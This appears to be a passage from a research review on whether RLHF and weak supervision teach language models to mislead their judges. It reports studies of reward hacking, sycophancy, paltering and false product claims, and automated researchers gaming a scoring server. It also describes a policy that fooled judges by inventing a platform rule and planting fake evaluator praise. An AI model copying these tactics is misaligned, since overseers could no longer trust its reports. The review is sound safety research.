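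After training, the model's wrong programs tended to pass the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full tests and the original's passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's program fooled the evaluator. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests. The reward had trained the model to pass tests like these and didn't cover errors that such tests miss.

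The experiment measured wrong answers but did not establish what the policies believed. One probe almost perfectly recognized the bad programs of a model deliberately trained to write them (it scored 0.993, where 0.5 is guessing), but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF policy. The probe may not transfer between the two kinds of model, but one would also expect this result if the policy did not represent its wrong programs as wrong.

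### The passages that the reward model never saw

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, originally planned to extend this work to AI feedback. When they reran the reading experiment with the general reward, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original. But they noticed that a trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers. Wen and colleagues' published starting model already answered B 88.5% of the time.

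Chandna and colleagues traced the problem to the training code, which cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They showed GPT-4o the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the policy's argument, without any of the passage. The policy therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, the reward model couldn't recognize it, and the policy could gain reward mainly by sounding right.

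Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer inputs, and had the policy reason before answering. In a further run, they kept the new model and the reasoning but again withheld information.

| Run | Does the policy see the whole story? | Does the reward model see it? | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment, Llama 2 | No | No | About 50% |
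| Repaired, Llama 3.1 | Yes | Yes | 72%, up from 49% |
| Llama 3.1 with the passages cut again | No | No | Close to guessing |

In the repaired run, reward and accuracy rose together, which shows that the general reward model can train a policy to read correctly when both are given the text.

The evidence is less clear on why the reward hacking disappeared. Chandna and colleagues attribute the hacking entirely to the missing information, but they report that it was already gone in the third run, when the information was missing again. The new model, the reasoning or one of several smaller changes must have played a part. The definition of reward hacking also matters. Chandna and colleagues count a run as reward hacking when the reward rises and accuracy falls. A policy whose reward rises while its accuracy stays near 50% doesn't count, although it fits the hypothesis of Wen and colleagues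 that RLHF raises the reward without improving correctness.

The rerun covered only one of the three experiments, because each run needed eight large graphics processors for about three days. It did not repeat the human study or the version with the task-specific reward. In the programming task, Chandna and colleagues found that the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the policy's programs to 384 tokens. That limit could have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, so the loss of readability may be partly a side effect of the set-up, though they did not test this.

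#### The reply

The original researchers replied that the limited information was part of their design, because human raters with little time can't check a long text either, and that judges in earlier debate experiments had not seen the full text of the story. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other help in deciding whether an argument was right, and that the original paper never discusses the choice. A table in its appendix omits the passage from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the policy's inputs, so readers could not have inferred the design from it. The original researchers defended the shortened passages by saying that popular training software routinely cuts long inputs, though the largest developers may have enough computing power to avoid this. They still call the effect unintended, but accept that people can disagree about what counts as unintended.

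#### What survives

Nobody has rerun the measurements of human judgment, so the finding that people approved the trained policies' wrong answers far more often still stands. Chandna and colleagues' findings bear on why this happened and how often it would happen elsewhere. The reading experiment is no longer evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading when the reward model can see the relevant text. But the flaw they repaired was that the judge lacked the evidence, so the original result is still relevant to training with such a judge. It resembles what happens when a language model trains on its own unchecked verdicts, as in Zhou's self-play experiments.

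The control policy was trained on correctness and improved, which would be hard if the passages contained no useful information. If that run used the same shortened passages, the policy must have learned from the few that were sufficient or from clues in the wording of the options.

The programming result is less vulnerable. Its reward depended on two real tests, and about two thirds of the problem descriptions were complete.

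Neither reading experiment tested the situation that matters most for honesty training, in which the policy knows the facts and the judge doesn't. In the original experiment, neither the policy nor the judge had the story, so the policy may have been bluffing but couldn't have been hiding an answer it knew. In the repaired experiment, both had the story.

### When the policy has the facts and the evaluator does not

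Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained small Llama models as assistants in a simulated shop. The assistant could see a table of each product's features, but the customer could not. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer and said which of two conversations it preferred, without learning whether the purchase had turned out well. During RLHF, the customer's satisfaction rose while the true value of the purchases fell below zero, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the assistant told a customer who needed an 8K television that two sets had this resolution when neither did.

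In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), the same group examined how the training had affected the assistant's regard for the truth. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. For the cheapest product in each of 1,200 scenarios, the researchers varied what the assistant knew about the feature the customer wanted. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B then claimed the product had the feature.

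| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The feature is not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In the bottom row, the assistant is given the correct information, as the policy was in Cundy and Gleave's experiments, so the result is better evidence about honesty than the result from the reading task. Before RLHF, the assistant's claim that a product had the feature was a fairly good sign that it did. After RLHF, the assistant made that claim about most products, whatever information it had.

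The researchers also estimated the assistant's beliefs by asking it a multiple-choice question about the feature and recording the probability it gave each option. Their index of indifference to truth is 1 minus the absolute correlation between these beliefs and the assistant's claims. The index is 1 when claims are unrelated to beliefs and 0 when they always follow or always contradict them, so it separates indifference from systematic lying. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. The assistant's beliefs changed much less than its claims did, which suggests that it still had most of the information but no longer reported it reliably.

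The assistant also used more paltering, which is misleading someone with literally true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Paltering became 57.8 percentage points more common in the shopping task, and its estimated harm to the customer nearly doubled. A judge that checks each statement for falsehood would miss it. In two other sets of prompts, which covered advice and politics, the four kinds of misleading language tracked increased by only about 4 to 10 percentage points. A language model labeled the misleading language. It agreed with the majority of human raters in 70% to 90% of cases, but the raters agreed poorly with one another.

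Liang and colleagues designed the shop so that satisfying customers conflicted with telling them the truth, and they used a model to simulate the customers during training. They compared ordinary RLHF with a version that showed the simulated customer what happened after the purchase before asking for a rating. When they tested the finished assistants on 200 people in ten scenarios, the participants responded in the same way as the simulated customers.

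| Measure (ratings from 1 to 5) | Customer rated the conversation | Customer first saw the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' rating straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Their rating after learning whether the product met their needs | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the purchase (1 is best, −1 is worst) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted buying | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two assistants about equally right after the conversation, and only the outcomes showed a difference between them. A developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant. The same kind of training produced a more truthful assistant when it rewarded conversations based on their outcomes, which suggests that the problem was what evaluators could see when they gave their ratings.

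### Invented sources in released models

These experiments used specially trained models, but Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for similar effects in models already released. Training on human approval might encourage invented references, because they look as good as real ones to anyone who doesn't check them. Naboulsi put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve open-weight models at different stages of training, and had a judge with web access check whether the cited works existed.

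The share of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training, the stage that includes RLHF, to 56.7% after it. Asking for sources made fabrication much more common in the post-trained models but not in the base models, a difference of 47.8 points. A simple preference model given only surface features, such as the number of citations, ranked the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

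This pattern fits reward hacking, but it would also appear if post-training had taught the models to follow instructions, including requests for sources they didn't have. Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise most on the questions where it was most tempting, but it did not. Partway through the study, the checking judge also became worse at finding real works, which inflated some of the fabrication rates. Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven", because proof would require changing the reward during training and seeing whether fabrication changed with it.

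### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

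One of the changes was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". Its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. A user who rates a reply immediately is much like the customer in the simulated shop, because neither has yet seen the results of the advice.

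This is evidence that approval can push a real product towards pleasing people, but it gives little indication of how large the effect is. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, gave no measurements of sycophancy and had changed several things at once, including how the model used memories of past conversations. Sycophancy also isn't the same as lying, since a model can flatter or agree without asserting anything false. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has led to misleading behaviour in real products, and doubt only how much of this carries over to the usual practice of training on hired raters' judgments. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses mathematically how biases in preference data can skew the reward and change a model's behaviour.

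The tests before release did not catch the problem. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. Those signals were largely the same kind of approval used in training, so they could not show that users were approving of the wrong things. OpenAI had no pre-release test specifically for sycophancy, and it said afterwards that it was adding one.

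## Whether honesty carries over to questions the supervisor cannot answer

The simulated customers became better judges once they saw how their purchases turned out, but many questions never have an outcome that a judge can see. A developer could grade the policy only on questions the judge can answer and hope that it stays honest on the rest. Its honesty there depends on whether it learns from those grades to tell the truth or to say whatever the judge would believe.

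### Two policies with the same score

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for its owners to follow. A model in the system predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to the owners. Some sequences stop thieves, but others swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage looks just as good.

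The model must represent the tampering in some form to predict the footage that follows it, so the owners want to ask the model whether the diamond is still there. They train a reporter, an extra component that reads the model's internal computations and answers questions. The training cases are simple enough for the owners to know the answer.

The reporter could learn to be either a direct translator or a human simulator. A direct translator converts the model's own representation of events into human terms. If the model tracks what occupies each point in space, for example, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag". A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and reports that. In honesty training, the corresponding policies are a truth-teller and a judge-pleaser.

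| What happened | What the camera shows | Truth-teller: "Is the diamond there?" | Judge-pleaser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| The system replaced it with a perfect fake | Diamond | No | Yes |

The owners can correctly label the cases in the top two rows, and both policies answer them correctly, so training on them gives no reason to prefer either policy. The policies differ only in the bottom row, where the owners are wrong.

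Training on cases like the bottom one would favour the judge-pleaser, because the owners would label "yes" as the right answer. If a judge grades 30 of 1,000 yes-or-no answers wrongly, a truth-teller scores 970 points and a judge-pleaser scores 1,000. Leaving out every question the judge might get wrong gives both policies the same score, so the result depends on which one the training algorithm happens to find.

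Christiano and colleagues think it is not obvious whether training would produce an honest model or a judge-pleaser, which gives the answers the judge would believe. They want a training method that works even in the worst case, so they reject a method once they can describe one plausible scenario in which it fails. They show that training could produce a judge-pleaser, but not how often it would.

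There is some reason to hope that honesty carries over to questions the judge cannot answer. Yue and Vance found that a grader's knowledge hardly carries over to new questions, but a model can be honest without new knowledge from the judge, by reporting what it already represents.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this hope at OpenAI, with a small model in the place of a human supervisor and a large model in the place of a future system that outperforms people. They reasoned that a model able to write complicated code should also represent whether the code does what the user asked, so a supervisor only has to draw that knowledge out. The experiment has three steps:

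1. Train a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples. These weak labels include its mistakes.
2. Train a large model, the student, on the weak labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do. This is the ceiling.

If the student outperforms its supervisor, the result is weak-to-strong generalization. The researchers measure its size as

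performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor).

Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time, the student 78% and the ceiling model 90%. The student has recovered 8 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, for a score of 0.4. A student that pleased the judge perfectly would copy all the supervisor's labels and score 0, and one that told the truth and knew as much as the ceiling model would score 1. Small changes in accuracy can change this ratio a lot when the ceiling is only slightly above the supervisor.

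The researchers tested models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. The largest model was pretrained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary training on weak labels | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no questions about language, common sense and ethics | Over 0.2 with very weak supervisors, often over 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
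| Choosing the best move in chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, over 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size | Supervising in several small steps, through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people prefer | About 0.1, almost never over 0.2 | Unsupervised training beforehand |

Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every setting, but the gains were smallest on reward modelling, the preference task. This task is the closest to honesty training because it is what the judge does in RLHF. The researchers did not train a policy against the resulting reward models.

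#### How much the student copies

Burns and colleagues also measured how often the student gave the same answer as its supervisor. On yes-or-no questions, a student that always gave the true answer would agree with the supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right, while one that perfectly pleased the supervisor would always agree. Students trained in the ordinary way often agreed noticeably more often than the supervisor was right, so they had copied some of its errors.

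The copying increased during training. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's true accuracy often rose at first, then fell before it had seen every example once. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the performance gap recovered by about 5 percentage points on the preference task and 15 on the language questions. But finding that moment requires correct labels, which a weak supervisor can't provide. The researchers expect that ordinary training on unlimited data would end in perfect imitation and a performance gap recovered of 0.

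Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. The researchers suggest that pretrained models have trouble reproducing the mistakes of other, smaller models. This helps the truth-teller, but they name two reasons why it might not last:

- Future models will probably represent human behaviour very well, so "what a person would say here" could be much easier for them to learn than the quirks of a small model.
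- The text used for pretraining already contains human-level answers to tasks like these. Knowledge that no person has might be harder to draw out.

These students also trained on a fixed set of labels, so unlike the policy in Zhou's self-play experiments, they couldn't learn by trial and error which wrong answers the judge would accept.

#### Letting the student overrule its supervisor

The most successful remedy on the language questions was to add a training term that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical fraction of the gap recovered from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The student also copied the weak labels less, so in a few settings it matched the correct answers better than the weak labels it had trained on.

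Later methods build on the same idea by deciding which weak labels to trust. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found that some weak labels harm the student. They trained a classifier to predict which questions the strong model can answer, and used the strong model's own answers to those questions as labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) warns that confidently wrong labels can destabilize the student when the questions change.

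These methods rely on the student's own judgment wherever it is confident. That helps if the student's confidence reflects the truth, but it can't correct the student's confident mistakes.

### Automated researchers and a nearly closed gap

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reports a much larger gain. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem in parallel, each with its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting suggestion. They shared findings on a forum and submitted predictions to a server that returned the performance gap recovered.

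The weak supervisor was a version of Qwen with half a billion parameters, and the student had 4 billion. The main task was again to decide which of two chat replies was better. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a score of 0.23. After five more days, the automated researchers reached 0.97. The nine copies worked for 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000.

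*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes several of the methods. Most use the student's own signals to decide which weak labels to trust. One, which scored 0.93, searched the student's activations for a direction that gave consistent answers when the two replies were swapped, then gave more weight to training examples where this direction agreed with the weak label. Another, which scored 0.75, kept only the half of the examples whose weak labels best fitted how the student already grouped similar texts.

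#### Transfer to other tasks

The researchers then applied two of the methods to mathematics and programming, where the task was to decide whether a solution was correct. They could adjust settings but not change the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, about double the human baseline for code. The other method scored 0.75 on maths and made performance worse on code. This method relied heavily on the student's answers before any training, which were much less accurate for code.

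The trial at production scale was less successful. On Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's training systems, a method found by the automated researchers improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The two accounts differ on which method this was. Anthropic's summary calls it the most effective one, but the technical account identifies it as a method that had scored 0.78 on the small models. That method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, partly from the student's own preferences, and on the production data those preferences were too faint to be useful. The researchers suspect that they measured the preferences too crudely, by having the model choose A or B in a single word. They also tried only one idea.

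#### A search guided by the right answers

The 0.97 also depended on information that a real weak supervisor wouldn't have. The server calculated each score from the correct labels, and the automated researchers could submit as often as they liked. They never trained on those labels, but they used the scores to choose which methods to keep. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their test set in effect served as a validation set, which is data for choosing between methods. No such server exists for questions that nobody can answer. Burns and colleagues also checked their methods against correct labels many times, although they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks.

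The automated researchers also exploited the scoring. Some tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored highest. Others changed one prediction at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. On maths, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the weak supervisor. On code, one simply ran the programs. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught, and none of the researchers had predicted these tricks. This was reward hacking by models meant to make supervision safer. People could recognize it because they had the correct labels and could read the methods.

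The success on maths and code is better evidence than the 0.97, because the methods came from a different task. But it still involves only one pair of small models.

### When a second goal pulls the other way

The student's only goal in these experiments was to match the labels. In honesty training, the policy also earns a task score, and lying can raise it. In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) asked in which cases a student departs from what the weak supervisor teaches when a second goal conflicts with it.

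The supervisor taught the student to prefer the harmless reply in each pair. The researchers divided the test cases by what each model knew. They counted a model as knowing a case if, after training on correct labels, it gave the right answer a probability of at least 0.75.

| | Weak supervisor knows | Weak supervisor does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model knows | The supervisor would notice a mistake | The supervisor would not notice, though the strong model could do better |
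| Strong model does not know | The supervisor would notice a mistake | Neither model is reliable |

They trained one student for harmlessness alone and another for harmlessness plus a conflicting goal. In one version, the second student earned an extra reward for preferring the harmful reply whenever it already leaned that way. In a more realistic version, it also trained on 4,000 examples of helpful replies, which can conflict with harmlessness because the most helpful reply is sometimes harmful.

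The deception score is calculated from the cases that the student without the conflict got right and the student with it got wrong. It is the share of those cases that fall in the top-right cell of the table. If the second goal makes 200 answers wrong and 80 of them are in that cell, the score is 0.4. The researchers argue that an ideal student would give way to the second goal in that cell last, because the supervisor has the least control there.

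On reward modelling, most scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some were above 0.5 when the smallest GPT-2 model was the supervisor. Scores rose with the strength of the student and fell with the strength of the supervisor when the other was held fixed. The researchers found the same pattern when they trained models directly on preferences, including versions of Llama 3 with up to 70 billion parameters.

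The researchers tried using only labels that were both correct and confident, and tried giving less weight to uncertain ones, but neither change reduced the score much. They also had the weak model supervise a middle-sized one, which then supervised Mistral 7B. This consistently lowered the score and raised accuracy, perhaps because the middle-sized model could handle some cases that the weak one couldn't, but the score stayed well above zero.

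#### Whether this is deception

The models in this experiment chose between two texts and made no statements, so they didn't lie as the MASK benchmark defines lying. The experiment also used a different model, the copy trained on correct labels, to estimate what the student knew.

In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asked for ways to steal electricity. The supervisor gave the harmless reply a probability of 0.43, and the strong model trained on correct labels gave it 0.99. The student trained on weak labels for harmlessness alone gave it only 0.53, and adding the second goal lowered this to 0.30. Since the student had barely got the case right before, it is hard to say that it knew the right answer when it got the case wrong.

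The same pattern would appear, more simply, even if the student did not detect what its supervisor knows. Where the supervisor is unsure, its labels push the student only weakly towards harmlessness, so a second goal can easily outweigh them. This would also explain why using only confident labels failed, since that leaves nothing to oppose the second goal on the uncertain cases.

Yang and colleagues instead infer that stronger models are more prone to deceive, because the deception score grew faster than the top-right cell as students became stronger. But the size of the cell doesn't show how firmly the student held the answers in it. The researchers accept that their results without a conflicting goal are ambiguous, because the mistakes could come from the supervisor's wrong labels. They also ran each experiment only once.

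This pattern is a problem for an honesty penalty. The losses are concentrated where the supervisor can't detect them, as the deterrence condition predicts for a coverage gap. A developer who tested the student only on cases the supervisor understood would underestimate the damage.

#### A later test

Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) ran the closest later test in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*. They define blind-spot deception as cases where the strong model gives the right reply a probability below 0.25 while the weak model gives it one between 0.25 and 0.75, and they report these cases as a share of all the strong model's errors. They compared four ways of training the two models on two harmlessness datasets.

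The share ranged from 0.002 to 0.457. The highest value came from pairing a weak model trained with RLHF with a strong one trained with RLAIF. That pairing reached only 0.073 on the other dataset, where the worst result (0.162) came from a weak model trained by imitating good replies. The researchers call these findings exploratory because they have only eight results, all from Llama models.

Osooli and colleagues confirmed that a strong model's confident errors can gather where the supervisor is unsure, and that the frequency of these errors depends heavily on the training method. This supports the concern about blind spots, but their measure is further from a test of lying. They added no conflicting goal, and the model's confidence in a wrong reply is no evidence that it knows the right one, so they did not test whether it hides anything.

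### Supervisors that make the same mistakes

The benefit of weak supervision also depends on how much the two models' mistakes overlap. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured this overlap in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, after subtracting the amount expected by chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors were unrelated, so only agreement beyond that counts as overlap.

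The researchers trained students of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from supervisors of 1 to 3 billion, using 12 pairs of models and 15 of the language tasks from OpenAI's study. The more similar the mistakes of the supervisor and the untrained student, the less the student gained (a correlation of −0.85). Part of this correlation arose because the accuracy gap between supervisor and student also varied across pairs. After allowing for that gap, the correlation was −0.35, which is still unlikely to be chance. The researchers point out that this doesn't prove that similarity causes the smaller gain.

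They then separated two sources of improvement by comparing the student's answers with those of its supervisor and of a copy trained on correct labels.

| Type of question | Student's accuracy | What a right answer must come from |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor wrong, copy trained on correct labels right | 71.9% | The student's own knowledge |
| Supervisor right, copy trained on correct labels wrong | 42.2% | Knowledge from the supervisor |

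The top row is the relevant one for honesty on questions the supervisor cannot answer. When the supervisor gets a yes-or-no question wrong, a student that also gets it wrong must give the same answer. These students therefore repeated the supervisor's mistake in about 28% of cases where a better-trained copy would have been right. They sometimes told the truth and sometimes gave the answer the supervisor would approve, but were closer to consistently telling the truth.

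Supervisors averaged 79.2% accuracy, students 82.5% and the ceiling 86.3%, so the students recovered about 46% of the performance gap. Goel and colleagues argue that the true ceiling is higher, at 89.2%, because a student could also learn everything that only its supervisor knows.

As with the voting judges, the more capable of the 130 models compared made more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, a judge only slightly weaker than the policy may share many of its blind spots, so a developer can't simply choose the judge closest to the policy in ability. A much weaker judge may make mistakes that differ more from the policy's, but it also knows less.

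### The weak model as critic

A supervisor that can't label an answer may still give useful feedback on it. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a strong model answer a question, a weak model comment on the answer and the strong model revise it. The critic could point out a missing condition, for example, without knowing the solution.

The experiments used Microsoft's Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, and a 3.8-billion-parameter version as the critic. With one attempt per question, critiques raised accuracy on both benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions exactly. The table shows the share of questions on which at least one of 16 attempts succeeded.

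| Feedback before revising | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no revision | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| A new critique of each answer | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| One critique reused for all answers, chosen where possible because it had spoiled a right answer | 83.3% | 88.0% |

The bottom row raises a doubt about the size of the effect. On IFEval, answers revised after a critique chosen for having misled the model still scored 10 points higher than unrevised answers, so much of the improvement there may come from having a second try. The researchers didn't test the strong model revising its answer without a critique. On GPQA Diamond, the bad critique removed the whole gain, which is better evidence that the content of the critique matters.

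Jin and colleagues also trained strong models to answer as if they had already received a critique. For each question, the model answered, the critic commented and the model revised. The system kept a critique only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. The model then learned to give this kind of revised answer without seeing the critique. Average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. On 121 science questions, a smaller Qwen model rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the last round.

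The filter checks revised answers against an answer key, which limits what this shows about weak supervision. The weak critic suggests changes, but that check determines which suggestions the model learns from. For questions the supervisor can't answer, a judge would have to replace the answer key, and the policy could then learn which revisions the judge approves. Debate is one way to make such a judge more reliable.

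### What a test of honesty would have to measure

Burns and colleagues describe their set-up as a way to study honesty, but they measured accuracy. A student that outperforms its supervisor may be reporting what it believed all along, or the weak labels may have improved its beliefs. A student that copies a wrong label may be hiding what it knows, or may have come to believe the label. In both cases, the performance gap recovered is the same under either explanation.

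Yang and colleagues tried to test honesty directly in a small experiment with GPT-2 models, 400 unanswerable training questions and a conflicting goal of helpfulness. The supervisor taught the student to prefer refusing over making something up, and the paper reports the same pattern as with harmlessness. The experiment tests whether a model admits ignorance, not whether it conceals something it knows.

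A proper test would need a policy whose beliefs the researchers can establish, for instance because they gave it the facts, as Cundy and Gleave did. The policy would also need a reason to contradict those beliefs, and a penalty for dishonesty from a judge that understands only some subjects. The researchers could train the policy on those subjects and then compare its claims with its beliefs on the rest. Cundy and Gleave came close, but they varied how many lies their detector caught, not which subjects the judge understood. None of the weak-to-strong experiments above combines these conditions.

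Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, approach the problem without asking the weak model for a verdict. Several models answer the same question, and a small model estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without and then with another model's answer in view. The other model earns

log P(answer A, given answer B) − log P(answer A),

where B is its own answer. The idea is that honest, informative answers help predict what others will say. Someone who has solved a tricky problem, for example, can often guess where other people will go wrong. The researchers prove that if all the models start from the same expectations, none can gain on average by being the only one to stop answering honestly. No other stable arrangement pays any of them more.

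One test of the new method used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that earlier training had made deceptive. Rewards calculated by a 0.135-billion-parameter model restored most of the lost truthfulness. Verdicts from an ordinary judge worked less well, even when that judge had 7 billion parameters. In separate evaluations, ordinary judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, whereas the new method became more resistant to deception as the size difference grew.

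This is the most direct evidence here that a much weaker model can reward truthfulness, since the training had to undo deliberate deception. But the proof doesn't rule out other stable arrangements that earn the same reward. In principle, models that all swapped "yes" and "no" would predict one another just as accurately. The researchers also measured success by correct answers, which can differ from honesty, since models that shared a mistaken belief would earn a high reward for honestly stating it.

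## Helping a weaker judge with more reasoning, criticism or an opponent

Developers who train a model on a judge's verdicts can try to improve those verdicts by letting the judge reason for longer before it scores an answer, or by showing it another model's criticism of the answer. Both methods have helped in some experiments, but with both, training has also produced models that fool the judge.

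### A judge that reasons before it scores

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges that write out their reasoning with judges that give a score straight away. They used general requests to a chatbot, such as essays and advice, many of which have no answer key. In place of a key they used the verdicts of a much larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which they called the gold-standard judge. The experiment had three steps:

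1. The gold-standard judge scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9.
2. The researchers trained small judges, versions of Qwen3 with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to give the same scores. Some learned only the scores, and others also learned to imitate the large model's written reasoning.
3. They used GRPO to train policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against the small judges, and had the gold-standard judge grade the policies on 1,000 new requests.

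Before the policies were involved, the two kinds of judge looked about equally good. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the gold standard, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 85.9.

Judges with and without reasoning gave very different results in training. Policies trained against the judges without reasoning soon scored close to the maximum of 9 with their own judge, while their gold-standard scores peaked and then fell sharply. A larger judge only delayed the fall. Giving the judge a marking scheme written by the gold-standard model raised its agreement to 89.7, but the policies still learned to exploit the judge. Penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point didn't prevent this either.

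Policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges earned high scores from both their own judge and the gold standard. The gold-standard scores increased slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then rose sharply.

#### What earned the high scores

The researchers read the answers of the best-scoring policy, based on Llama 3.1 8B, and found that it had stopped doing what users asked. One user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The policy replied that a platform rule forbade it to write any text. It then added a line suggesting that its response had ended, a note written as if by an evaluator praising the refusal as correct and well explained, and finally the text of the supposed rule, worded to forbid exactly this request. The gold-standard judge accepted the rule as real and gave the answer 9 out of 9.

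The policy used this strategy consistently in the roughly 100 answers the researchers read. Earlier runs had produced similar tricks, so the researchers had already added warnings against them to the judge's instructions. Rewriting the instructions several more times didn't help.

The strategy also fooled a judge from outside the experiment. Arena-Hard is a benchmark in which a strong model, here OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compares each answer with a baseline model's answer. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on the benchmark's creative-writing requests, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Policies built on two Qwen models did not do as well.

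These answers are largely false, since the rule did not exist and the praise was undeserved. The researchers didn't test what the policy represented as true, so the answers may not count as lies under the MASK benchmark's definition. But a judge that believes an invented rule won't penalize a policy for inventing it.

The policy fooled two judges that were both far more capable than it was. It had more than a thousand training steps to search for a weakness, and the judge that supplied its reward never changed.

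The gold standard probably shared the weakness because the small judges had learned to reason like it. When the researchers trained reasoning judges only on the scores, without the large model's reasoning, the policies still learned to fool their own judge, but their gold-standard scores fell. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the large model's reasoning is essential for training a good judge. The same result suggests that a judge trained on that reasoning also inherits the large model's weaknesses.

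Longer reasoning raised the judges' agreement with the gold standard, from 79.9 for a judge that wrote 43 tokens on average to 89.3 for one that wrote 982. Policies trained against the brief judge also exploited it more severely. But longer reasoning can't supply a missing fact or skill, so it helps only a judge that could reach the right verdict with more thought. Making the judge commit to its own answer first has the same limit.

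### What an opponent adds

In debate, a second model about as capable as the policy looks for flaws in the answer. The judge then only has to decide whether a particular objection is right.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes a program that had to build a tree (a set of points that branch out from a root) with a given number of points *n* and a given total *s* for the sizes of all its branches. Some totals are impossible, but the program rejected only those smaller than *n* and missed the others. The judge accepted the program after finding that it worked on the sample inputs.

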